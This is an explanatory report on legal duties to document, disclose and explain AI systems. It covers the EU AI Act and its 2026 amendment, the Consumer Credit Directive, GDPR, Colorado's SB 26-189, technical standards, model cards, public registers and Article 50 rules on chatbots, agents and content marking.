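# Transparency and explanation duties for AI systems: what must be documented, what people must be told, and how decisions are explained

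## The three duties: document, notify, explain

Transparency and explanation duties are legal obligations on organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Documentation means keeping a record of how a system works, what went into it and where it fails. Notification means telling people that AI is in use. Explanation means telling someone who needs to know how the system works or why it gave a particular result. Most of the rules concern decisions with serious consequences, such as those about loans, jobs and school places, though some also cover chatbots and synthetic video.

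All three duties apply in consumer credit. Suppose a woman asks her bank for €6,000 to replace her car. The bank runs her data through a scoring model licensed from a software company, and refuses her because her score is below the cut-off. Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, in the text that the Council of the European Union adopted, requires the bank to tell her without delay that it has refused her, that the assessment was based on automated processing, and how she can get a human assessment and contest the decision. If she asks, the bank must also give her a clear and comprehensible explanation that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The bank must also have documented its assessment procedure and the information about her that it used.

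The European Union (2023) explained in the directive's preamble that it granted these rights because a credit score can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone line, as well as a loan.

### Roles and terms

The software company in this example is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. The applicant is the *affected person*, someone subject to a decision that another party makes with the help of AI. She doesn't use the system herself, so a rule that protects only "users" doesn't cover her.

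Telling an applicant "We used an automated score" notifies them, while "We refused you mainly because repayments already take 41% of your income" explains the decision. This explanation is *local* because it covers a single result. A *global* explanation covers the system's behaviour as a whole, for example that the model gives most weight to existing debt, then to time in the current job.

An organisation can satisfy one duty and fail the others. A lender that keeps a thorough technical file but sends out two-line refusals has met only the duty to document. A shop's chatbot may tell users at the start of every conversation that it is an AI, while nobody at the shop can say why it turned down a refund or what data trained the underlying model. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares standards and regulations and reaches the same view. It treats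 telling users that they are dealing with AI, explaining to an auditor how inputs become outputs, and disclosing information about the model and its training data as separate tasks.

In practice the explanation still depends on the documentation. If the software company never told the bank which inputs its model uses, the credit officer can't tell the applicant much when she calls.

Several terms determine which rules apply. Under the EU AI Act, a *high-risk system* is one with a listed use in an area such as hiring (for example, ranking CVs), credit or education, or one that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a *solely automated decision* is one made without meaningful human involvement that has legal or similarly significant effects, as when a website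 refuses a loan within seconds. *Principal reasons* are the specific main reasons that a US lender must give a refused applicant, such as several missed payments in the past year.

An *inherently interpretable model* is simple enough that its structure serves as the explanation. On a points-based scorecard, for example, five years in the same job might add 30 points and a recent missed payment might take off 25, and the applicant could redo the sum herself. Nobody can read a model of several thousand decision trees that way, so the lender uses a *post hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes afterwards.

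One common kind of explanation is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the result: existing debt −34, short employment −11, income +9. Another is the *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €2,500 less.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Suppose the model relied on the applicant's postcode, which correlates with debt in the training data. An attribution that gave her debt as the reason would sound sensible but be wrong. Article 18 entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation, but an explanation can easily be both without being faithful.

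### Who owes what to whom

Under the AI Act, the provider must give the deployer documentation, chiefly the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. If the provider builds on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model that many companies adapt, the model's maker must also give information to the companies downstream. Of the seven documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared, only the AI Act explicitly covers a chain of suppliers like this. Most of the others are written as if there were a single manufacturer.

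The deployer must tell the affected person that a high-risk system is helping to decide about her (Article 26) and explain the decision if she asks (Article 86). The provider has few direct duties to her beyond those in Article 50, which let people recognise an AI system or AI-made content. This division is awkward because a bank that uses such a system must answer the applicant's questions, even though the software company that provides it knows most of the answers.

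Both provider and deployer answer to regulators. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI. The office can order companies within its remit to give access to their systems, explain them, and keep the relevant data and documents. A company faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does not comply.

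That remit mainly covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national market surveillance authority would normally oversee a bank's scoring model. An equality body that suspects discrimination in a score can ask that authority for the documentation, and the authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The Act does not give the applicant a similar way to obtain the documentation.

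The Act lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed use poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk rules. The provider must still document that assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it.

These powers are useful only if a regulator exists to use them. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025. In summer 2026, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) listed only eight member states that had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for the Act, three of them provisionally.

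### Different meanings of transparency

Genovesi and colleagues compared the AI Act and six standards and guidelines against a common list of criteria and found that no two have fully compatible concepts of transparency. All seven treat transparency as dependent on the audience, but only four name auditors as an audience, and only two, the AI Act and a German specification called VDE SPEC 90012, clearly name regulators. All except IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for systems in general, include explaining individual outputs as part of transparency.

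The most important gap for the credit applicant is in ISO 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. It does not require disclosure that a system uses AI, and it does not mention affected people who are not users. A vendor that relied on the standard's idea of transparency could overlook the applicant entirely. The comparison was a pilot and required interpreting vague passages, so individual ratings are debatable, but the overall disagreement is too wide to be explained by a few debatable ratings.

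### Which rules apply, and from when

The table gives the position in early December 2026 for the main EU regimes and for Colorado, whose new statute covers all three duties.

| Regime | Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Notify and explain, for solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market then, 2 August 2027 |
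| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notify | 2 August 2026; for marking by generative systems already on the market then, 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 26, listed uses | Document and notify | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13, regulated products | Document | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain | Formally 2 August 2026; in effect probably 2 December 2027 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Document, notify and explain | 20 November 2026, through national law |
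| Colorado SB 26-189 | Document, notify and explain | 1 January 2027, unless litigation delays it |

These regimes have different triggers as well as different dates. The GDPR's explanation right covers only solely automated decisions. The credit directive applies when an assessment involves automated processing of personal data, and Colorado's law applies when a tool "materially influences" the decision. If a bank officer weighs every score before signing a refusal, the refusal could fall under the credit directive but not the GDPR right.

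The EU changed the AI Act's timetable only days before the original dates were due to take effect. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply in stages, with most of its high-risk rules applying from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, Parliament and Council agreed on a text in May 2026, and the EU published the amending regulation in the Official Journal on 24 July. In the recitals, it attributed the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which together would have made compliance much more expensive than planned.

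The delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them (including Article 13) and the obligations of providers and deployers (including Article 26). It is 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and a year for products under Annex I. Documentation duties for Annex I products may also shrink, because the Commission can now limit specific requirements, including Article 13, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection.

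Article 50 took effect on schedule. *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, reported that the transparency provisions became enforceable on 2 August. The only exception was in Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark synthetic content. The regulation allowed four extra months for systems already on the market before 2 August, though the Future of Privacy Forum at one point describes all of Article 50(2) as postponed. The extension ended on 2 December 2026, and the marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

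The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it has formally applied since August. But it covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the article that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the right probably has little practical effect.

The new dates also exempt any high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless its design changes significantly. One unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private lenders and employers. The company that supplied the bank's scoring model could therefore keep selling it after December 2027 without Article 13 instructions, as long as it doesn't significantly change the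 design. It is unclear from the regulation's wording whether routine retraining on fresh data counts as a significant design change. This may matter a great deal for credit models, which lenders retrain as the economy shifts.

For now, the refused borrower relies on the GDPR and the credit directive. She is better off than a job applicant screened out by a CV-ranking tool, who relies mainly on the GDPR. But the directive works through national law, and many countries have been slow to pass theirs. MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026) reports that in January the Commission gave those countries two months to notify it of their overdue measures on consumer credit and on financial contracts concluded at a distance. France had already acted by then. Service Public's *Consumer credit* (2025), a French government information page, traces the new rules to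 an order of September 2025, with two decrees following in 2026. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the Dutch version includes human intervention, an explanation on request and notice of a refusal.

Colorado reached its three duties by cutting back its 2024 AI Act, which would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops both requirements and relies on notices to consumers and disclosures after an adverse outcome, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, cautioned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the law's start. What refused consumers are told will depend on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by the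 effective date, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes.

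## The documentation a system must carry

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation, which regulators use to check that the system complies with the Act, and instructions for use, which deployers need to run the system properly. The two documents overlap a good deal, but the Act sets less strict requirements for the instructions on several points that matter for explaining a decision.

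### The technical file and the instructions for use

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The provider must keep the file for ten years and hand it over if an authority asks. For most listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, so anyone outside the company may well never open the file.

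Small firms may supply the same elements in a simplified form. In its 2026 amendment, the European Union set out to extend its concessions for small firms, where appropriate, to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises.

The table compares the two documents on the items that bear on explanation.

| Subject | Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Instructions for use (Article 13) |
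|---|---|---|
| How the system works | General logic, key design choices, what the system optimises for, relevance of the different parameters | No matching item |
| Training data | "Where relevant", origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning | "When appropriate", relevant information about the data sets |
| Overall accuracy | Metrics, test logs, signed and dated test reports | Expected accuracy, and known circumstances that may change it |
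| Accuracy for particular groups | Degree of accuracy for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used | The same, but only "when appropriate" |
| Explaining outputs | Assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs | "Where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output |
| Human oversight | Assessment of the measures needed | The measures themselves, including technical aids to interpretation |

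The item on general logic is the closest the Act comes to requiring a global explanation. A provider with a points-based scorecard could satisfy it by filing the scorecard. A provider whose model has several thousand decision trees would probably file a ranking of the inputs by importance, but Annex IV does not specify how to compute the ranking or how faithful it must be. The bank has no clear right to see this part of the file unless its contract grants one.

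The phrase "where applicable" seems best read as excusing only providers whose systems, such as scorecards, need no special explanation tool. Article 13 also requires every high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A provider could argue that the phrase also covers a model with no built-in means of explaining its outputs, since there is nothing to describe, but then a provider could escape the item by building a system that is harder to explain.

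Even the stricter reading may not give the bank what it needs to explain an individual decision. A credit officer can interpret a score of 512 if she knows that it corresponds to a 9% risk of default, but she may still not know why this applicant scored 512 and not 580. Article 13 clearly guarantees the first kind of understanding, but it is doubtful whether it guarantees the second. The bank must explain the decision, yet the Act has no equally clear rule that the software company must supply the means to do so.

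### How a fact gets lost on the way to the credit officer

Suppose the software company tests its scoring model on 20,000 past loans. The model correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid in 88% of cases overall, but in only 79% for the 1,500 borrowers under 25, compared with just under 89% for everyone else. Young borrowers are such a small part of the sample that readers can't detect the problem from the overall figure.

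The company will notice only if it breaks down its results by age. Annex IV requires metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, so this step is hard to skip, and age is on every application form. Breaking results down by ethnicity or disability is harder because data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. In 2026, the European Union extended that permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models.

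Once the company knows the 79% figure, it must put it in the technical file. It has more room to argue about the instructions, which need to cover group performance only "when appropriate". But printing only the 88% figure there would be risky, because Article 13 also requires, without that qualifier, that the instructions cover known circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks to fundamental rights. A vague sentence such as "performance may vary between demographic groups" can also hide the gap, and a bank can't do much with it.

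The figure may reach the bank on page 34 of a PDF that the procurement team files away. Article 26 requires the bank to follow the instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require every credit officer to read the PDF.

The Act's general rule on staff knowledge has also become weaker. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on firms, particularly smaller ones.

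The credit officer sees a score and a recommendation to refuse. Unless someone has put a warning about younger applicants on her screen or in the bank's manual, she will give the score the same weight for a 23-year-old as for a 50-year-old. If the company retrains the model six months later, the 79% may become 84% or 71%. The company has to update its file, but the old number could easily remain in the bank's training slides.

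The officer also needs to know which kind of error the model makes more often for young borrowers, and the percentage doesn't show this. The bank loses money when the model wrongly predicts that they will repay, and creditworthy people miss out on credit when it wrongly predicts that they will default. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics, but Article 13 does not clearly require it to pass that justification on.

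### What the standards add

Annex IV and Article 13 list topics but give little detail on how to write them up. Technical standards could supply that detail. They are voluntary, but when the European Commission publishes the reference of a European standard in the Official Journal, it becomes a *harmonised standard*, and a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission requested standards to support Articles 9 to 15, which cover both the technical documentation and the instructions for use, as well as Article 17 on quality management and Article 43 on conformity assessment.

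CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act existed, EN 18286 on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

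Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures, including for testing, data management and record-keeping. A software company that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to manage its documents properly, but this presumption does not extend to the content of those documents. Smaller companies may not need a full quality management system, since the European Union decided in 2026 to open a simplified form, previously limited to microenterprises, to all small and medium-sized enterprises.

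**ISO/IEC 12792.** This international standard deals with the content of the documents. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) sorts information about an AI system into four levels:

- The context level covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs.
- The system level covers intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, recommended and precluded uses, and performance.
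- The model level covers the algorithm, the features it extracts from the input, its settings and the data behind it.
- The dataset level covers where the data came from, how the provider prepared and maintains it, and its biases and limitations.

The 79% figure would fit under performance or functional limitations at the system level. If the model does badly on young borrowers because the training data contains few of them, that belongs at the dataset level. The standard is useful here mainly as a shared vocabulary. A bank can name the items it wants in a contract, and the software company will know what they mean. But the taxonomy does not determine which items the company must disclose, and a separate clause of the standard covers constraints on disclosure.

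ISO/IEC 12792 takes its basic terms from ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard that leaves out affected people who are not users. ISO/IEC 12792 partly corrects this, since its stated aims include better communication with society and regulators as well as with customers and users. CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged in November 2025, and national bodies had until May 2026 to do the same. It became a European standard but not a harmonised one, so a provider that follows it is not presumed to comply with Article 13.

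ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, covers how an organisation manages AI. Under it, the organisation sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard's list of controls includes technical documentation and information for users and other interested parties, but an organisation may omit a control if it justifies doing so.

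An outside body can certify the result. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government portal on quality, lists a companion standard from 2025 on how such bodies should work. A certificate would assure the bank that the software company has a process for deciding what to disclose, but not that the company had put the 79% in the instructions.

**prEN 18229-2**, the draft European standard on transparency, is the standard most likely to add detail to Article 13's requirements. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore aimed more at providers than at banks.

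Finding the right draft takes some care because the committee has rearranged the series. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still had transparency in part 3, together with human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité listed transparency as part 2, under development. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has an abstract about transparency under the title "Accuracy and robustness".

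The other two parts are further along. In May, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of part 1 on logging, went to national members for comment, a stage called the enquiry. The German comment period for part 3 closed on 7 October, according to DIN. DIN plans to issue its edition of the draft of part 2, the transparency standard, in January 2027, so public comment on it in Germany had apparently not begun by early December 2026.

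The quality management standard gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. CEN and CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. The finished standard came out the following summer, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* on the German data protection blog Dr. Datenschutz, and its reference reached the Official Journal that October. At that pace, the transparency standard would reach the Journal in late 2027 or early 2028, around when the rules for listed uses start to apply, or slightly later. Providers would then have to write their first instructions without it.

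To speed up the work, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

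The draft on logging has separate clauses on technical documentation and instructions for use. If part 2 follows the same pattern, it could clarify what providers must write about explaining outputs. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 already describes approaches to explainability.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

Many systems now contain a large language model from another company, which has its own documentation duties. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must keep a technical file covering its design, training, testing, computing power and energy use, which authorities can request. The maker must also give companies that build on the model a shorter set of information, specified in Annex XII, and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless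 they pose systemic risk.

These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

Suppose the software company uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and pass the figures to its scoring model. Annex XII entitles the company to information on the language model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex does not list accuracy for particular groups or ways of explaining an output. Article 53 also requires the information to give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so the company could argue for more. But it will probably have to run its own tests to find out whether the model misreads Polish payslips more often than German ones.

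The EU's code of practice for these models includes a *Model Documentation Form*, a template that sorts each item by audience. Companies that sign the transparency chapter agree to fill in the form, keep it up to date and normally answer downstream requests for further information within 14 days. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the code as voluntary. The duties in Article 53 still apply to companies that don't sign, which have to show their compliance some other way. When the code came out in summer 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

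European Parliament Research notes that signing does not bring a presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

### Model cards and system cards

Much of this documentation goes back to a voluntary practice among researchers. Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar and colleagues proposed the *model card* in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and covers its intended uses, the data, the metrics, the results for different groups, and ethical concerns and caveats.

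They wrote an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs and broke down its errors by age and gender. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this, as it hides the under-25 problem in the credit model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed a similar document for data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), and Annex IV now uses the word "datasheets" in its item on training data.

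A *system card* covers a whole product, including the filters, rules and interface around the model. Meta published one in 2022 on how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI used the name that year for its report on the image generator DALL·E 2. The leading AI companies' system cards have since grown into reports on capabilities and safety tests, often more than a hundred pages long. They are valuable to safety researchers, but a bank would find little in them about how reliably a model reads payslips.

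For a long time, companies decided for themselves when to publish a model card or system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier models, to publish a transparency report with each new one. They may include the report in either card.

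### Public registers

The refused applicant has no right to see the technical file, but she may be able to read the instructions for use. The Act requires providers to register most systems in listed uses in an EU database, with a short description of each system's inputs and operating logic and an electronic copy of the instructions. That part of the database is open to the public, except for areas such as policing and migration. She will probably have to wait until December 2027 to read the instructions there, and they will not include the 79% figure if the software company left it out.

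She would learn even less about a system whose provider has concluded that it poses no significant risk. Such systems must also appear in the database, but their entries don't include instructions for use, and the European Union decided in 2026 to shorten those entries further.

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their AI systems in 2020. The United Kingdom introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record has a short plain-language summary and a longer part on who is responsible, how the tool fits into the decision, what staff review, how people can appeal, and what data and model the tool uses. For an affected person,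 the record is in some ways more useful than an Annex IV file because it describes the decision as well as the software.

Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted only 33 published records as of January 2025, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. That is very low for the whole of central government. A missing record does not prove that a department broke the rule, since it may have had no tool in scope or qualified for an exemption.

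### How complete the documents are

The best-known measure for large models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it built its main model, the model itself and how people use the model, and they let companies respond before publication. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

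The average fell partly because the researchers added harder indicators and new companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The index measures what companies disclose, not whether it is true or useful to a particular reader. Still, the gap between IBM and the rest suggests that most companies could disclose far more than they do. The Article 53 duties may not raise the scores much, because most of the new documentation goes to authorities and business customers, and the index counts only public information.

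Smaller developers' documentation has similar gaps. Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani, Xinyu Yang and colleagues examined the model-sharing site Hugging Face in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024). Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models had a card, but the models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers usually filled in the section on training and most often left out those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A lower accuracy for borrowers under 25 would belong in the last two.

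## Telling people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content

Most documentation reaches only authorities and business customers. Everyone else gets much less information under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, when software is inferring their emotions or sorting them by age, and when AI made the video they are watching. These duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so a furniture shop's chatbot needs a notice just as a bank's does.

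The European Commission published its guidelines on the article, the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the article took effect. The title of the Commission's covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), indicates that they were formally still a draft. An Official Journal version existed by 2 December, when Jarovsky (2026) linked to it in her newsletter post *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

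The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. This could matter in practice, because the guidelines go further than the wording of the article on both AI agents and deepfakes.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Who benefits | What they can learn | Main exceptions, apart from law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
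| 50(1) | Provider of an interactive system | The person interacting with it | That they are dealing with AI | The AI is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider of a generative system | Anyone who checks the content | That AI generated or altered it | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
| 50(3) | Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Everyone exposed to it | That the system is operating | None |
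| 50(4), deepfakes | Deployer | The audience | That AI generated or altered the content | Lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical works |
| 50(4), text on matters of public interest | Deployer | The readers | That AI generated or altered the text | Human review plus editorial responsibility |

Article 50(5) requires all this information to be clear, easy to tell apart from its surroundings, and available no later than when a person first encounters the system or the content. This applies to each person separately, so a notice to the first visitor does not cover the second.

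### Chatbots and other interactive systems

Paragraph 1 applies when four conditions hold:

- The software is an AI system as the Act defines it, which rules out an ordinary out-of-office reply.
- The provider intends it to interact, meaning that the person and the system can respond to each other. A spam filter doesn't do this, and neither does a door that opens when it recognises a face.
- The interaction is direct.
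- The other party is a natural person and not another machine.

A single question and answer counts as an interaction, even if the AI starts the conversation. The paragraph does not cover the bank's scoring model because the loan applicant never exchanges anything with it. A separate duty requires telling people when such a model is helping to make a decision.

The third condition is the hardest to apply in customer service. If an employee uses an AI tool to draft replies, reviews them properly and sends them herself, the customer is dealing with the employee and paragraph 1 requires no notice. If the AI sends the replies, the customer must get a notice, even if an employee could step in. The European Commission added this point to stop companies from avoiding disclosure by giving a human a nominal role in the process.

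A provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission bases this test on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first identifies who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and then considers how well-informed and attentive an average member of that audience would be in the circumstances. The exception applies only if that person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI.

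A code-review assistant available only to professional developers is obviously AI to its users, who don't expect a colleague to be typing the suggestions. A chatbot on a shop's help page is not obviously AI, because customers may well think that a person is answering, especially if it has a human profile picture or a natural-sounding voice. The provider can't rely on general knowledge that chatbots exist, because people who know about them may still not recognise one.

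The Commission also says that a provider can't rely on the exception where the public has access and some users are children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities. Taken literally, this would make the exception unavailable for almost every consumer product. Yet the Commission's examples of obvious AI include the assistant built into a home appliance and the computer-controlled characters in some single-player games, and children use both. The examples are easier to accept than the rule, because nobody expects a home appliance to have a person behind it. A company with a general-purpose consumer chatbot would still be unwise to rely on them.

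The law enforcement exception covers, for example, an AI system that police use undercover, if a law allows this and sets suitable safeguards. It does not cover a police chatbot that the public can use to report crimes.

### Notices that work and notices that don't

In most cases, a single prominent notice before the first exchange is enough, such as "You are interacting with an AI system" next to the box where the user types. On the phone, the system has to say the notice aloud.

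In riskier settings, the European Commission expects users to be reminded that they are dealing with AI. These settings include services that children or elderly people use, AI companions to which users may become attached, conversations with people in distress, complaints handling, and advice on money, insurance, law or health. The Commission's guidelines set no interval for reminders, and the Commission warns that people learn to ignore notices if they see too many. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it.

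Several common kinds of notice are not enough by themselves:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions, a manual or a web address
- a hidden watermark or metadata that the user can't perceive during the conversation
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like avatar that may mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
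- a tone or jingle without words

A technical description fails because a customer who has never heard of a large language model still doesn't know whether a person or a machine is answering her. She can't tell from a general statement that the website uses AI either, because the site may use AI to recommend products while people answer its chat.

### Agents must say for whom they act

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a hotel or negotiating a contract, and often contacts people who never chose to use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's help desk for the Act treats agents as AI systems under the ordinary definition, not as a separate legal category.

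The guidelines nevertheless set a special rule for agents, which must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Providers often can't predict when an agent will contact a person, so they must design it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to the person instructing it at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

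Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission also requires agents to disclose whom they are acting for, to make clear who delegated the task and who is accountable for it. A hotel clerk who receives a request from an agent, for example, needs to know whose booking it is and who will pay. But a provider whose agent said only "I am an AI" could argue in court that it had done all that the Act requires.

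Proving an agent's identity is harder than stating it, because a fraudulent agent can also claim to act for a well-known company. The Commission suggests electronic credentials, such as those in the EU's digital identity wallets, as one way for the recipient to check. It asks for verifiable identification only as far as feasible.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Paragraph 3 concerns systems that people may not notice. An *emotion recognition system* infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A *biometric categorisation system* uses such data to assign people to groups, for example by age or gender. The paragraph therefore covers software that detects anger in a caller's voice, but probably not software that detects it only in the words of a typed complaint.

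The duty falls on the deployer because it controls where people encounter the system. It must inform everyone exposed, including children, even if it analyses the recordings later. The guidelines give two examples. In the first, a game shows a pop-up before it starts, telling players that it records their faces to capture their emotions. In the second, an exhibition puts a visible notice at every entrance to a room where cameras sort visitors into age groups.

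The notice need not give the reason for the analysis, although data protection law may require the deployer to explain that elsewhere. Giving notice also doesn't make a system lawful. The Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, even if people are told about it. Outside those areas, emotion recognition is always high-risk. The notice duty has applied since August 2026, well before most of the high-risk rules.

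### Machine-readable marks

A notice in the original chat window is lost when people share AI-generated pictures or text elsewhere. Paragraph 2 therefore requires providers of generative systems to mark audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to provide a way of detecting the mark.

Output is exempt from marking if the system only does standard editing or doesn't substantially change the input. The European Commission includes grammar correction, red-eye removal, translation and the colouring of black-and-white photographs in this exemption. A summary needs a mark, and so does a photograph if AI has changed its meaning by removing a person. The exemption for translation is generous, since a poor translation can also change the meaning of a text.

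The duty does not cover source code, single words, short captions, or messages that only machines read. Strictly technical output can also be exempt if it stays within the provider's and deployer's organisations and only a fixed group of professionals sees it.

The Act requires the technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues concluded in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that in most cases no single technique yet meets all four requirements. Companies that sign this voluntary code therefore normally apply two techniques.

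The first is *digitally signed metadata*, a statement attached to the file that AI generated or altered its contents. The provider signs the statement with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public certificate can check who signed it and whether someone has since tampered with it. C2PA is an open standard for recording where media files come from. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, considers it the only technology that meets the Code's criteria. However, the metadata is attached to the file rather than the picture itself, so a screenshot does not include it.

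The second is an *imperceptible watermark*, a pattern in the content itself. In an image, it may consist of changes to many pixels, too small to see, which a detector can find even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. It is harder to remove than metadata, but a determined attacker may manage it.

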